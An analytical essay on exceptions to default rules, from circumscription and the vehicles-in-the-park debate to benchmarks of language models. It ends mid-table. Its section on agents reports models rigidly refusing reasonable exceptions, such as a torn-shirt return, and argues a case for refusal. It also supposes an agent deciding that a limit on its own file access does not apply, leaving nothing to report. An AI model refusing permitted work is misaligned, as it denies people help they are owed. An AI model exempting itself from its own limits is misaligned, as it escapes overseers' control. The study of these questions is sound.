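∀x (bird(x) ∧ ¬ab(x) → flies(x))

Under this rule, every bird flies unless it is abnormal. TU Dresden's *Introduction to Nonmonotonic Reasoning* (2017) points out that we still cannot conclude in classical logic that Tweety flies, because Tweety could be abnormal. Circumscription adds the assumption that nothing is abnormal unless the facts require it. There are four possibilities for Tweety.

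| Does Tweety fly? | Is Tweety abnormal? | Does the rule allow it? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Yes | No | Yes |
| Yes | Yes | Yes |
| No | Yes | Yes |
| No | No | No |

Of the three rows that the rule allows, only the first has no abnormal bird, so the program infers that Tweety flies. Adding the facts that Tweety is a penguin and that penguins do not fly rules out the first two rows, and the program then infers from the third that Tweety is abnormal.

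McCarthy's 1980 definition would not have given this result. It compared two possibilities only if they agreed on everything except what was abnormal, so it could never rank a normal Tweety that flies above an abnormal one that doesn't. McCarthy's *Applications of Circumscription to Formalizing Common Sense Knowledge* (1985) fixed this by letting the program also vary which things fly. But the programmer has to choose carefully what may vary. In McCarthy's full set of axioms, things in general do not fly, so even an ordinary bird counts as abnormal in that respect. If the program may also vary which things are birds, penguins, ostriches and canaries, and it has no facts about any particular bird, it eliminates all abnormality by concluding that there are no birds.

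McCarthy also made things abnormal only in particular aspects, because a single kind of abnormality would block every default about birds for a penguin, including the one that birds have feathers. A penguin is abnormal in the aspect that governs flying but not in the one that governs feathers, so we can still assume by default that it has feathers.

### Penguins, Quakers and Republicans

So far, "penguins do not fly" has been a strict fact. McCarthy preferred to make it a default as well, so that a penguin might fly under some unspecified condition. But then two defaults apply to Chilly and give opposite answers. In Reiter's system, whichever one the program applies first blocks the other. The program can therefore end up believing either that Chilly flies or that Chilly doesn't, and the system accepts both sets of beliefs, which Reiter called extensions.

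People have no trouble choosing between the rule that birds fly and the rule that penguins don't. All penguins are birds but few birds are penguins, so the rule about penguins is more specific and takes priority. Frequencies give a reason to prefer the more specific rule. Suppose that 990 out of 1,000 birds fly and the other 10 are penguins. The rate of flight is then 99% for birds and 0% for penguins. Once we know that Chilly is a penguin, we no longer need the rate for birds, because being a penguin already includes being a bird.

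Neither system applied this principle automatically. Reiter and Criscuolo (1980), in *Some Representational Issues in Default Reasoning*, found that defaults which look fine in isolation can interact to give anomalous conclusions, and that someone then has to rewrite them. For example, the rule about birds can become

bird(x) : flies(x) ∧ ¬penguin(x) / flies(x)

which applies only if nothing known rules out that x flies and is not a penguin. It no longer applies to Chilly, which leaves the rule about penguins unopposed. It still applies to Tweety, and the program does not have to prove that Tweety isn't a penguin.

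In McCarthy's version, the programmer adds an axiom that penguins are abnormal in the aspect that lets birds fly. Each new kind of flightless bird needs two axioms, one to switch off the general rule and one to state the new default. He also gave a more general scheme in which the programmer states only which classes inherit from which and what each class is ordinarily like. If penguins inherit from birds but ordinarily lack some property that birds have, the scheme blocks them from inheriting it.

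Specificity does not settle every conflict. In Reiter's example, known as the Nixon diamond after the shape of its diagram, Richard Nixon is both a Quaker and a Republican. Quakers are normally pacifists and Republicans normally are not, and neither group contains the other. Default logic again gives two extensions, but with no reason to prefer one. Circumscription concludes that Nixon is either an abnormal Quaker or an abnormal Republican, and leaves open whether he is a pacifist. McCarthy admitted that we would have concluded as much without circumscription, and that the only gain is avoiding a contradiction.

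Frequencies do not help either. Suppose that 90 out of 100 Quakers are pacifists, 900 out of 1,000 Republicans are not, and five people belong to both groups. All five could be pacifists, or none of them, without changing any of these numbers, so one would have to ask about those five people to find out.

Reiter's other example is a man whose wife lives in Vancouver and whose employer is in Toronto. People normally live in the same city as their spouse, and normally in the same city as their employer. Under circumscription, it follows that he lives in one of the two cities. McCarthy found this not entirely satisfactory, because a man who is already an exception to one of these rules is more likely to be an exception to both, and might live in Calgary, for example. Minimising abnormality avoids a second exception where possible, even when the first makes it more likely.

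### What "birds fly" means

Penguins make "all birds fly" false but not "birds fly," which is a kind of sentence called a generic. Generics can be claims about most members of a group, but McCarthy thought that this was only one of their uses. If you hire someone to build a bird cage and they leave off the top, you can refuse to pay, even though you never said that your bird could fly. But if your bird is a penguin and you complain that they wasted money on a top, a judge will say you should have told them it was a penguin. Here "birds fly" serves as a convention that the customer must mention if the bird can't fly, and this convention would work even if most caged birds were penguins.

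Similarly, "the meeting is on Wednesday unless we decide otherwise" states a policy, which people can follow without knowing how often meetings move. A system that learns only from how often things happen has no direct evidence about conventions or policies. It can count how many birds fly, but it can't work out from that count alone what a customer expects when nobody mentions flying.

The convention also has a weakness. It works only if the person who should mention the exception thinks of it.

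### A boat with no oars

McCarthy called this difficulty the qualification problem. The rule that you can cross a river in a rowboat holds only if the boat doesn't leak and has oars and rowlocks that are unbroken and fit each other. Someone can always think of another condition, and a rule that listed them all would be almost impossible to use. McCarthy imagined giving a puzzle about crossing a river to an inventive dunce, who suggests a bridge, then a helicopter, then objects that a sea monster might swallow the boat.

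McCarthy proposed to write instead that a boat can cross a river unless something prevents it, and to circumscribe the "something". The program then assumes that the only obstacles are those whose existence follows from the facts it has been given. It doesn't have to rule out sea monsters and other obstacles one by one, and it can withdraw its conclusion if a leak is added to those facts. This solves the problem of writing the rule down, but McCarthy was explicit that the conclusion is right only if the program has taken all the relevant facts into account. We can assume that it has when the river is part of a puzzle, but for a real river this is a conjecture.

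In one of his examples, a program plans to move one toy block onto another. Its rules list three things that could prevent this: one of the objects is not a block, something is on top of one of them, or the block is too heavy. The program checks all three, finds no problem, and concludes that the move will work. If it has no way to represent glue, it reaches the same conclusion even when the block is glued to the table.

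A default rule is dangerous for a system with few features, because the system treats as normal any case whose abnormality it cannot detect. It also detects fewer exceptions than a system with many features, so it applies the rule more often. Reiter's paper opens with a verse that fits this problem: "If I don't know I don't know / I think I know." Suppose that 20 independent faults can each stop a boat, and that each occurs on 1% of trips. A program that can detect all 20 will find a fault on about 18% of trips, while one that can detect only five will find a fault on about 5%. The second program will approve the other 95% of trips, and about 14% of those will fail. Because it reports fewer faults, its boat will also appear more reliable.

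The glue is what this report calls an untracked feature, as the display case was for a sorting machine that represented only colour, shape, surface and glow. Using circumscription, that machine would conclude that the displayed rube is normal. McCarthy noted that the results depend on which predicates the programmer uses to state the facts, and compared choosing them to choosing a coordinate system. Goodman made a similar point about simplicity with his example of grue.

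A default can also favour caution. McCarthy describes someone who wants to reach a station on the other side of some railway tracks. Crossing is unsafe if there may be a train on the tracks, so the person takes the bridge unless they know that the tracks are clear. But they should not conclude that there is a train, because then they would think they had missed their train and give up. In Reiter's notation, the second part of this rule is "there is a train on the tracks" and its conclusion is "it is unsafe to cross". The rule is sensible for trains, which are common and deadly, but someone who applied it to every conceivable hazard would never cross anything. The rule also requires the system to have a feature for trains.

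### Language models as writers of exceptions

In the systems of the 1980s, people wrote both the defaults and the exceptions. *ABD* (Batzoglou, 2026) tests whether language models can write the exceptions themselves. Each of its 600 problems gives the model a default rule and usually six to nine small worlds, each with 9 to 12 objects. Some objects break the default, and the model has to write one logical formula that identifies these abnormal objects in every world.

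One of ABD's defaults, with invented meanings in place of its bare letters, is "anyone who supervises a trainee shares an office with a first-aider, unless they are abnormal". In a sample problem with this default, the formula may mention only who supervises whom and who is a trainee, so the model has to find a pattern in those facts that picks out the abnormal people. If the formula could also mention offices and first-aiders, the problem would be trivial, because the abnormal people are those who supervise a trainee and share no office with a first-aider.

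A formula is valid if it marks every exception as abnormal. Marking everyone is always valid, so Batzoglou also counts how many objects a formula marks beyond the minimum needed. A solver finds that minimum by choosing objects in each world without having to follow a single formula, so some of the excess may be unavoidable. For example, if the facts a formula may use are the same for two supervisors and only one is an exception, any valid formula has to mark both.

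Batzoglou ran eleven models between January and March 2026, with one attempt per problem, and then checked their formulas on five fresh worlds for each problem. The table shows results for seven of the models. The counts of extra exceptions cover valid formulas only, and length is the number of symbols in the formula.

| Model | Valid on the worlds shown | Valid on fresh worlds | Extra exceptions per world shown | Extra exceptions per fresh world | Average length |
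| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Grok 4.1 fast | 95.2% | 82.2% | 1.51 | 2.54 | 11.0 |
| DeepSeek-Reasoner | 95.9% | 80.6% | 1.55 | 2.64 | 10.8 |
| Gemini 3.1 | 98.0% | 69.7% | 1.30 | 2.37 | 12.3 |
| Kimi K2 thinking | 71.5% | 64.8% | 1.84 | 2.85 | 11.1 |
| Opus 4.6 | 98.8% | 62.2% | 1.05 | 2.24 | 14.7 |
| GPT-5.2 | 92.2% | 61.5% | 1.25 | 2.45 | 22.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 85.2% | 24.8% | 0.42 | 1.37 | 65.9 |

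Opus 4.6 found a valid formula for nearly every problem, but more than a third of its formulas missed an exception on the fresh worlds. Batzoglou chose the original worlds, but not the fresh ones, to defeat simple shortcuts. The fresh worlds were therefore no harder, and the drop is probably worse than it looks. For most models, even the formulas that stayed valid marked about one more unnecessary exception per world than on the original worlds.

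Missing facts affected some models much more than others. In one version of the task, some facts are missing and the formula has to be valid however they turn out. Opus 4.6's formulas were valid on fresh worlds in 87% of problems with complete facts but only 49% of problems in this version, while Kimi K2 thinking's rate rose from 58% to 71%. The Opus 4.6 formulas that were still valid needed only about 0.25 more exceptions per world than with complete facts.

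In the sample problem, a formula that marks everyone who supervises a trainee as an exception can never miss a real one, in any world, because only those people can break the default. But it also marks many people who are normal. Marking fewer people requires a narrower formula, which may rely on coincidences in the worlds the model was trained on.

GPT-5.4's formulas came closest to the minimum number of exceptions on the worlds shown, but they were about six times as long as those of Grok 4.1 fast, and fewer than a third of the valid ones remained valid on fresh worlds. Batzoglou attributes this to formulas that split the known exceptions into separate cases. On problems that several models had solved, valid formulas remained valid on fresh worlds 85% of the time if they were no longer than the formula used to build the problem, and 28% of the time if they were longer.

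## A war memorial, a torn shirt and rules with unstated exceptions

People who write laws, shop policies or instructions for a friend rarely list every exception. They expect whoever applies the rule to recognize a case they did not have in mind. Legal philosophers have argued for decades about how people do this, and their standard example is a rule that bans vehicles from a park.

The example of a rule banning vehicles from a park comes from H. L. A. Hart, a legal philosopher at Oxford, who lectured at Harvard in 1957. In the published version, *Positivism and the Separation of Law and Morals* (1958), Hart observed that the rule plainly bans cars, but it is unclear whether it bans bicycles, roller skates, toy cars or aeroplanes. He concluded that a general word such as "vehicle" has a core of settled meaning surrounded by a penumbra of debatable cases. A judge who knows what the word means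 can apply the rule to a car, but has to choose whether to apply it to a bicycle, ideally by considering what the rule is supposed to achieve.

Hart also described how a judge can get the penumbra wrong. The judge picks out three features of a standard vehicle: it normally travels on land, can carry a person and can propel itself. The judge then treats these features as the definition of a vehicle in every context, so the rule bans an electric toy car but admits bicycles and aeroplanes. In effect, this judge has taken the natural extension of a single example. Hart argued that logic does not determine which features to pick, so he rejected critics' common complaint that such judges use too much logic.

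### A truck on a pedestal

Lon Fuller of Harvard replied in the same volume of the *Harvard Law Review* with *Positivism and Fidelity to Law* (1958). He imagined that some local patriots want to mount a Second World War truck, in perfect working order, on a pedestal in the park as a memorial. Other residents think it would be an eyesore and invoke the ban on vehicles.

This case is hard for Hart because the truck is plainly a vehicle, with all three features his judge picked out. If the meaning of "vehicle" settles the core cases, the ban covers the memorial, which seems silly. In *A Critical Guide to Vehicles in the Park*, Schauer (2008) points out that the example works only because the word applies. If the patriots had wanted to plant a bed of poppies instead, nobody would have thought of the ban.

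Fuller argued that easy cases are easy because of the rule's purpose. We know without thinking that the rule keeps out a noisy car, whether it exists to keep the park quiet or to protect people walking there. We don't notice that we are considering the purpose, because every plausible purpose gives the same answer. The truck on its pedestal makes no noise and endangers nobody, so the answer changes even though the word "vehicle" fits the truck as well as it fits the car.

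The purpose can therefore work as a distinguishing feature, though an unusual one, because nobody can see it by looking at the truck. Someone has to work out what the rule is for, which can also be difficult, and then predict whether this truck would interfere with that purpose. The table shows what three possible purposes would imply for a car, the truck and a brass band.

| Possible purpose | Car driving through | Truck on its pedestal | Brass band |
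| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Keep the park quiet | Keep out | Admit | Keep out |
| Keep people safe | Keep out | Admit | Admit |
| Keep the view unspoiled | Keep out | Keep out | Admit |

A system that learned the ban from a record of a thousand cars turned away at the gate could not choose among these purposes, or between any of them and the plain rule "no vehicles". Everything in the record was both a vehicle and a nuisance, so the purpose is a constant feature, in the terms used for the sorting machine. Asking what the drafters had in mind might not settle the question either because, as Schauer explains, Fuller meant the purpose that a reasonable person would see the rule as serving, which can differ from the drafters' own.

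It is unclear whether a bicycle counts as a vehicle, but the truck clearly does. In the truck's case, Schauer writes, "our language does not fail us but our law does." A classifier that looks for exceptions by measuring its own uncertainty might give a bicycle a 55% chance of being a vehicle and flag it for review, but it would give the truck 99% and apply the ban.

Fuller's other example is a law that fines anyone who sleeps in a railway station. One man is a passenger waiting for a delayed train at 3 a.m., sitting upright and gently snoring. Another has settled down for the night with a blanket and pillow, but the police arrest him before he falls asleep. Fuller asked whether a judge who frees the passenger and fines the other man has been unfaithful to the law. Reading the law by its purpose adds an exception for the passenger, but it also extends the law to someone its wording does not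 cover, which is much more alarming than allowing a memorial in a park.

### In defence of Hart

The truck example makes Hart's position look weaker than it is. He argued that if courts treated every question as open to reconsideration in light of social policy, the idea of a rule controlling their decisions would make no sense. There can be borderline cases only if there are lines. He also separated what the law is from what it ought to be, so he could say both that the ban covers the truck and that the ban needs an exception.

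Hart moved some way towards Fuller. Schauer recounts that Hart later described legal rules as always subject to exceptions that nobody can list in advance, much like the open-ended "unless" in a default rule. In 1983 Hart conceded that a legal system could use a rule's purpose as well as its language to mark out the core. The remaining dispute was whether law has to work this way, as Fuller believed, or merely can.

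Schauer thinks Hart conceded too much when he said that rules must always be open to new exceptions. Some legal systems don't let judges, officials or police officers rewrite a rule whenever they think another outcome would be better, because they may be mistaken. Sticking to the rule occasionally leads to a bad result, and in the 1889 New York case *Riggs v. Palmer* it would have led to a very bad one. Elmer Palmer killed his grandfather, whose will left him property. The statute on wills made exceptions for fraud, duress and incapacity but not for murder. The judges on both sides agreed that its wording gave Palmer the property, but the majority refused to let him have it.

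### Muddy feet and guide dogs

Fuller and Hart also disagreed, at least implicitly, about how people actually use rules. Struchiner, Hannikainen and de Almeida (2020), in *An experimental guide to vehicles in the park*, tested this with 200 volunteers, about half of whom had some legal training. The volunteers read stories about four rules, which banned shoes in a house, vehicles in a park, sleeping in a station and phones in class. In one kind of story, someone breaks the wording of the shoe rule by trying on brand-new shoes indoors, but the floor stays clean. In another, someone dirties the floor by walking in barefoot with muddy feet, which the wording allows. The table gives the estimated chance that a volunteer would call the behaviour a violation.

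| | Purpose respected | Purpose defeated |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Wording obeyed | 4% | 22% |
| Wording broken | 62% | 93% |

A rule's wording and purpose both mattered, but wording mattered more, and the pattern was similar among volunteers with legal training. Only the park rule did not fit this pattern. The researchers had used a toy car as the harmless vehicle, and most volunteers probably didn't think it was a vehicle.

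The preference for wording also depended on which questions people were asked. In another study, with 364 people, Struchiner and colleagues asked some participants only whether the person broke the rule, or whether the person broke the rule and its wording. These participants rated harmless breaches of the wording and harmful behaviour that the wording allowed about equally, at 3.5 on a scale from 1 to 7. Participants who were also asked whether the person deserved moral blame rated the harmless breaches at 4.6 and the harmful behaviour at 3.5. People seem to use "broke the rule" more literally when they can express blame separately.

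Another of their studies shows that a rule's wording and purpose together don't always explain how people apply it. A restaurant owner bans dogs so that they won't bother the customers. Of the participants who considered a quiet dog that customers could mistake for a toy, 90% said that its owner broke the rule. For a guide dog, only 48% said so. Participants rated the two dogs as almost equally unlikely to bother anyone, and they were at least as sure that the guide dog was a dog as they were about the other one. Perhaps they considered the owner's need for the guide dog, or knew that restaurants usually admit guide dogs. A system given only the ban's text and stated purpose would have no reason to treat the two dogs differently.

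### Shirts, flour and red lights

Someone can believe that a customer has broken a rule and still decide to help. When a language model works as an agent, acting on someone's behalf, the practical question is what to do. DiSorbo, Ju and Aral (2026) put this question to people and models in *Teaching AI to Handle Exceptions*.

The researchers wrote ten scenarios, each with a policy and a reason to depart from it. In one, a student hands in a paper late after misreading "12pm" as midnight. In another, an airline customer with an unchangeable ticket wants to fly home early to say goodbye to a father who is entering hospice care. Each scenario had six versions of varying severity, for a total of 60 cases. In December 2024, 303 people in the United States answered all ten scenarios, each at a randomly chosen severity, so each case received about 50 answers. The researchers gave the same cases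 to thirteen models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4. Both people and models had to answer yes or no.

In one scenario, a shirt company accepts returns only in original condition, and a customer wants to return a shirt that arrived torn. Of the people who saw this version, 72.7% would process the return, generally because the damage was not the customer's fault. In another, a friend who needs flour for a birthday cake has set a $10 limit, and the cheapest flour costs $10.01. In this case, 92.3% would buy the flour. The table shows some of the other results.

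| Request | People who granted it |
| --- | --- |
| Run a red light to help someone who has fainted | 83.3% |
| Give food stamps to a family $1 over the income limit | 79.1% |
| Deliver a pizza 0.01 miles outside a 10-mile radius | 59.6% |
| Deliver a pizza 15 miles outside the radius | 9.4% |

The models almost always refused to make an exception, and severity made little difference. People were significantly more willing to make an exception than OpenAI's models in all 60 cases, Anthropic's in 58, Meta's in 55 and Google's in 48. OpenAI's o1 rejected the torn shirt on the grounds that it was not in its original condition, which is true but ignores how the shirt got torn.

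The policy presumably exists to stop customers from returning clothes that they have damaged themselves. The distinguishing feature is that the damage came before the purchase, which the prompt states. The flour case is slightly different because its distinguishing feature is the size of the breach. GPT-4o registered the size, since its replies acknowledged that the difference was only a cent before refusing to buy the flour. This looks like an outweighed feature. A model's written reasons are not a reliable record of how it reached its answer, but they do show that the information was available.

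Language models showed a similar rigidity on an earlier test, MoralExceptQA. In 2022, Jin and colleagues asked models to predict whether people would permit someone to break a rule, for instance by cutting in line or interfering with another person's property. According to DiSorbo and colleagues, the models did little better than chance, and often predicted that people would either always allow the breach or never allow it. The two tests measure different things, because a model can correctly predict what people would permit and still refuse to do it.

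The newest models in DiSorbo and colleagues' comparison date from the first half of 2025, so their refusal rates may not apply to current models. The differences between companies' models suggest that rigidity depends on how developers train a model.

### Ethics lessons and fifty explanations

DiSorbo and colleagues then tried several ways to bring the models closer to people. The simplest was to tell the models to decide by a particular ethical theory, such as consequentialism, which judges an action by its results, or deontology, which judges it by duties and rules. This changed the models' reasons much more than their decisions. GPT-4o refused to buy the flour under both theories. Its reason under consequentialism was that the friend might be upset, and its reason under deontology was that it had a duty to follow the instruction.

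Prompting a model to reason step by step helped a little. The researchers measured the gap between the model's refusal rate and people's in each case, then averaged the gaps. For GPT-4o-mini, the average fell from 45.3 percentage points to 40.6.

Fine-tuning, or training an existing model further on a small set of examples, had a much larger effect. One version used only people's yes-or-no answers, and another also used their explanations, such as that the shirt company was liable for damage in shipping. The table gives the average gap in percentage points.

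| | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No fine-tuning | 42.6 | 37.4 |
| Fine-tuned on answers | 29.3 | 16.2 |
| Fine-tuned on answers with explanations | 15.9 | 21.9 |
| Fine-tuned with explanations, then tested on new scenarios | 23.6 | 15.8 |

A gap of 16 points is smaller than it sounds, because a model that always did what most people preferred would have an average gap of about 18 points. It would never refuse in the cases of the torn shirt, the flour, the red light and the food stamps, while between 8% and 27% of people did. The comparison also shows a weakness of the measure. A model can reach a gap of zero only by refusing torn shirts 27% of the time, but a shop would probably prefer a consistent policy.

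The researchers conclude that explanations were critical, and that models may need to learn how people decide as well as what they decide. GPT-4o's results fit this, but Gemini did slightly better with bare answers. The comparison is also cleaner for Gemini, which learned from all 303 people in all ten scenarios, both with and without explanations. OpenAI's fine-tuning service rejected many of the training sets, so GPT-4o learned from 303 bare answers in each of four scenarios, but from only 50 explained answers in each of five. Explanations may well help when there are few examples, but it seems doubtful that they are necessary.

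The researchers fine-tuned each model on one scenario and tested it on the other nine. Most likely, GPT-4o could already recognize the relevant features, and the training made it give them more weight. Fifty short explanations about flour can hardly have taught it what matters in a dispute about a torn shirt. We would expect this result with an outweighed feature.

A model could also narrow the gap by refusing less often, whatever the request. To check for this, the researchers shuffled the six levels of severity and compared, for instance, a model's answers about expensive flour with people's answers about cheap flour. The answers matched best when the levels were in their true order, so the models had learned something about when to make exceptions. However, all ten scenarios describe policies that many people would sometimes bend, so the experiment does not show whether a model that has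 learned to be flexible about flour would also bend a rule that it should never break.

Oddly, Gemini did better on new scenarios than on the ones it had trained on. This may be because several fine-tuned models contributed to the figure for each new scenario. If the researchers averaged those models' refusal rates before comparing them with people's, some of the models' errors would have cancelled out.

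### When refusing is the better policy

There is a case for the models' rigidity in these results, and part of it is arithmetic. Suppose that 1,000 customers ask for returns that the wording of a policy forbids, and 20 of them deserve an exception. An agent that refuses everyone makes 20 mistakes. An agent that judges each request and gets 95% of them right makes 50, because it wrongly refuses one deserving customer and wrongly accepts 49 others. The second agent would have to be right more than 98% of the time to make fewer mistakes than the first.

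With these numbers, the agent that uses its judgment does better once a wrongful refusal is about 2.6 times as bad as a wrongful acceptance. For someone who has collapsed in the street, the ratio could be in the thousands. That agent also does better if exceptions are common. So rigidity makes most sense when deserving cases are rare and hard to recognize, and refusing them does little harm. Struchiner and colleagues add some arguments from legal theory, including that following the text is quicker and cheaper, and that it lets people who disagree about values know what to expect from one another.

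The scenarios also make exceptions look easier than they are, because they present the reason for each exception as a fact. A real customer service agent has only the customer's word that the shirt arrived torn. Once people learn that saying so gets a refund, some will say it about shirts they tore themselves, and the claim will no longer distinguish shirts that arrived torn from those torn later.

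The more serious worry is about authority. The friend's $10 limit is both a prediction about what flour should cost and a decision about the friend's own money, which the shopper has no obvious right to change. In 2026, companies are giving agents real decisions to make and the means to carry them out, so an agent that grants itself exceptions can do much more harm than overspending by a cent. An agent told not to change files outside one folder might reason that the rule exists to prevent damage, that its own change is harmless, and that the rule therefore does not apply. This argument has the same form as the one for letting the truck into the park, but here the agent is interpreting a limit on itself, and it may favor the exception because that would let it finish its task.

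Hart's way of describing exceptions would make an agent much easier to supervise. An agent that follows Hart would conclude that its change breaks the rule and that the rule ought to have an exception, so it would have something to report. An agent that follows Fuller might make the same change but could conclude that the rule never covered it, and then it would have nothing to report.

DiSorbo and colleagues accept that rigidity may be better when exceptions have serious legal consequences or affect many other people. They also note that professionals might follow policy more closely than the members of the public they surveyed. Survey respondents, unlike employees, don't have to explain to a manager why they accepted the shirt. So it would be a mistake to treat the survey answers as the correct level of flexibility for an agent at work.

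### Asking whoever made the rule

An agent that meets a possible exception can also ask the person who made the rule. The shopper can message the friend, and the customer service agent can refer the torn shirt case to a manager. Asking avoids both the silly refusal and the unauthorized exception. The manager can also improve the rule by deciding what to do about all shirts that arrive torn, so the agent need not ask again. The town council could likewise change its ban to "no vehicles except war memorials".

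DiSorbo and colleagues did not offer this option. They scored each reply by its first word, so a model that would otherwise have asked a question had to begin with yes or no. In one reply, GPT-4o refused to buy the flour but recommended that the shopper tell the friend about the price. The researchers counted this as a refusal, although telling the friend is sensible and might well lead to the flour being bought. People faced the same restriction and mostly said yes, so the difference between people and models is real. But the refusal rates probably make the models look less useful than they would be in a conversation.

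Like the sorting machine, an agent must notice a possible exception before asking about it, and it can't ask about everything. GPT-4o noticed the one cent, and a model that can read a returns policy can probably notice that a shirt arrived torn. Roboticists have developed methods for deciding when a question is worth the interruption.

Sometimes there is no time to wait for a ruling. In an old example from the jurist Samuel von Pufendorf, which Schauer mentions, a law forbids drawing blood in the streets, and a surgeon has to perform an emergency operation there. The surgeon has to act first and explain afterwards, and so does the driver who sees someone faint beyond a red light. The case of the family $1 over the income limit is somewhere in between, because the policy offers them benefits in up to 45 days, and a supervisor might answer within an hour.

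Whoever writes a rule can give the agent a limited allowance in advance for ordinary cases that are too small or too frequent to ask about. The friend could let the shopper exceed the budget by 1%, which covers flour at $10.01 but not at $10.25. The shirt company could let its agent accept any shirt under $30 that a customer reports as damaged on arrival, up to two per customer each year. Such allowances limit what exceptions can cost, even when the rule's writer hasn't foreseen every reason for them.

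## Irregular verbs and rare photographs, or exceptions learned one at a time

Some exceptions don't follow from any purpose or principle. Nothing about the verb "go" explains why its past tense is "went", so everyone who learns English has to learn it as a separate fact. About 180 English verbs are irregular, and the rest add -ed. Young children say "went" correctly for a while and then start saying "goed" as well, along with "comed" and "holded". Their parents almost never use these forms, so the children must be extending the rule themselves.

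An image classifier faces a similar task when its training set contains a single photograph of some unusual kind. In both cases, the training data include the exception and its correct answer, but the learner has to memorize them.

### Children who say "goed"

Linguists call these errors overregularisation. Gary Marcus, Steven Pinker and colleagues counted them in *Overregularization in language acquisition* (1992), using 11,521 past tense forms of irregular verbs from the everyday speech of 83 children. The median error rate was 2.5%. The first error came after a long period of correct speech, but errors never outnumbered correct forms.

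*Overregularization* (1990), by Marcus, Ullman and colleagues, is an earlier version of the study and gives figures for individual children and verbs. A boy named Abe made errors 23% of the time, compared with 2% for Adam and 3% for Sarah, so differences between verbs are easiest to see in his record.

| Verb | Abe's correct past tenses | Abe's errors | Error rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| say | 277 | 3 | 1% |
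| find | 142 | 3 | 2% |
| eat | 82 | 20 | 20% |
| go | 113 | 57 | 34% |
| come | 19 | 54 | 74% |
| draw | 1 | 6 | 86% |

Children make fewer errors on verbs whose irregular forms their parents use often. The correlation between error rate and parental use averaged −0.34 and was negative for 18 of the 19 children with enough data, but it accounts for only about 12% of the variation in error rates between verbs. For example, the parents of one child, Abe, used "said" and "went" about equally often, but he got "go" wrong far more often than "say".

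Marcus (1996), in *Why do children say "breaked"?*, explains the errors with a memory and a default rule. To produce a past tense, a child searches memory for an irregular form, which blocks the rule if found. Otherwise, the child adds -ed. Adults do the same, but their memories of irregular forms are stronger because they have heard them more often. Many adults still say "strived" because "strove" is rare and hard to recall.

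Only the identity of the verb marks it as an exception. The child knows which verb it is and has usually memorised its irregular form, but does not always retrieve that form in time. This explains why errors fade gradually, from 4.2% in preschoolers to 2.5% in first grade, 1% in fourth grade and about one in 25,000 opportunities in adults. It also explains why the errors begin only after children have learned to add -ed. Before then, a failure of memory leaves the verb bare, as in "I sing yesterday". Adam marked the past tense on 8% of the regular verbs that needed it before his first overregularisation, and on 73% afterwards.

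Correcting children seems to make little difference. In one recorded conversation, a child says that a teacher "holded" some baby rabbits. The adult twice offers "held", but the child keeps saying "holded". According to Marcus, the child doesn't need to understand the correction, because hearing "held" often enough will strengthen the memory of that form until it reliably blocks the "-ed" rule.

*More overregularizations after all* (2000) argues that Abe, Adam and Sarah each went through a substantial period of overregularising, and that most children would have a low overall rate even if they treated the wrong form as a real alternative. This is plausible because a few common verbs dominate any recording. Suppose a child uses ten common verbs 100 times each with 1% errors, and 20 rare verbs twice each with 50% errors. The overall rate is then 2.9%, although the child is guessing on two thirds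 of the verbs. A low average therefore shows that the child gets the common exceptions right, but not that the child knows most of the exceptions.

### One network for "walked" and "went"

In 1986, David Rumelhart and James McClelland showed that a learner could make these errors without having a rule. They trained a single neural network to turn the sound of a verb into the sound of its past tense. For regular and irregular verbs alike, learning strengthened connections between sounds. Training on "sing" and "sang" linked "ing" to "ang", while training on "glow" and "glowed" linked "ow" to "owed". The network could then produce "growed", because "grow" sounds like "glow".

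Pinker and Alan Prince published a long criticism in 1988. Rumelhart and McClelland had started the network on ten very common verbs, eight of them irregular, and then added 410 more, most of them regular. The network began to overregularise when they added these verbs, but children's vocabularies don't change so abruptly. It also produced strange past tenses for some regular verbs, such as "membled" for "mail". And since it received only the sound of a verb, it could not learn that someone rang a bell but soldiers ringed a city. The difference between those two verbs was an untracked feature, in the terms used for the sorting machine.

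Marcus and his colleagues then tested the network's explanation on children. If regular verbs pull irregular ones towards -ed, children should make more errors on "feel" because it resembles "heal" and "peel", and their errors should increase when they learn many regular verbs. The study found neither effect. But children did make slightly fewer errors on verbs such as "sing" that sound like other irregular verbs, such as "ring" and "drink". Marcus and his colleagues concluded that children store irregular verbs in something like Rumelhart and McClelland's network, and handle regular ones with a rule.

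These findings count against one explanation of the errors more than against neural networks in general. In *Evaluating learning trajectories of neural morphology acquisition models*, Kodner, Khalifa and colleagues (2025) say it is unclear whether recent networks, which often inflect words well, are suitable models of how people learn to do so. They attribute much of the confusion to inconsistent training and testing methods.

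A large language model has read "went" so often that it should almost never write "goed". Invented words are a better test of whether it has a rule, since it cannot have memorised them. According to *MORFES* (2026), a benchmark for modern Greek, earlier researchers found that large language models are biased towards common real words and may return a form of one when asked to inflect an invented word. This reliance on memory is the opposite of the error made by a child who says "goed", applying the rule where a memory should have blocked it.

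Another experiment found a preference for the common form. The choice between "a" and "an" depends on the next sound, and far more English words take "a". In *How Do Language Models Represent and Use Phonological Information for Allomorph Selection?* (2026), researchers gave three models a Chinese sentence to translate, with an invented token in place of the noun. They varied only the part of the token's internal representation that carries the relevant sound. This strongly shifted the models' choice of article, but the models leaned towards "a", much as a default can outweigh a feature that points the other way.

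A network can learn a set of exceptions without being able to extend their pattern to new cases. Some Spanish verbs change their stem in certain forms, so that "poner" gives "pongo" and "pongas" but "pones". *Frequency matters* (2024) reports that transformers, the type of network behind language models, reproduced these stems better after more exposure to such verbs, but did not necessarily extend the change better to unfamiliar ones. *Character-aware Transformers Learn an Irregular Morphological Pattern Yet None Generalize Like Humans* (2026) compares networks with 107 Spanish speakers on 15 invented verbs, and reports that none of the networks extended the pattern as the speakers did.

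The amount of data may also matter more than the difficulty of the rule. *Community size rather than grammatical complexity better predicts Large Language Model accuracy* (2025) tested models on the plurals of 30 invented words in each of English, Spanish, Catalan and Greek. The models' accuracy followed the number of speakers more closely than the complexity of the grammar, so even a simple rule may take a lot of text to learn.

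### How many exceptions a rule can survive

Children learn that adding -ed is a general rule, but they rarely treat the change from "sing" to "sang" as one. The linguist Charles Yang, in *A User's Guide to the Tolerance Principle*, proposes a test for when a learner should adopt a rule. If the rule could apply to N words, and e of them are exceptions, the learner adopts it only if

e ≤ N / ln N

where ln is the natural logarithm. For 100 words the limit is about 21.7, and for 1,000 it is about 144.8. The table rounds down to whole words.

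| Words the rule could apply to | Exceptions it can survive | Share of the words |
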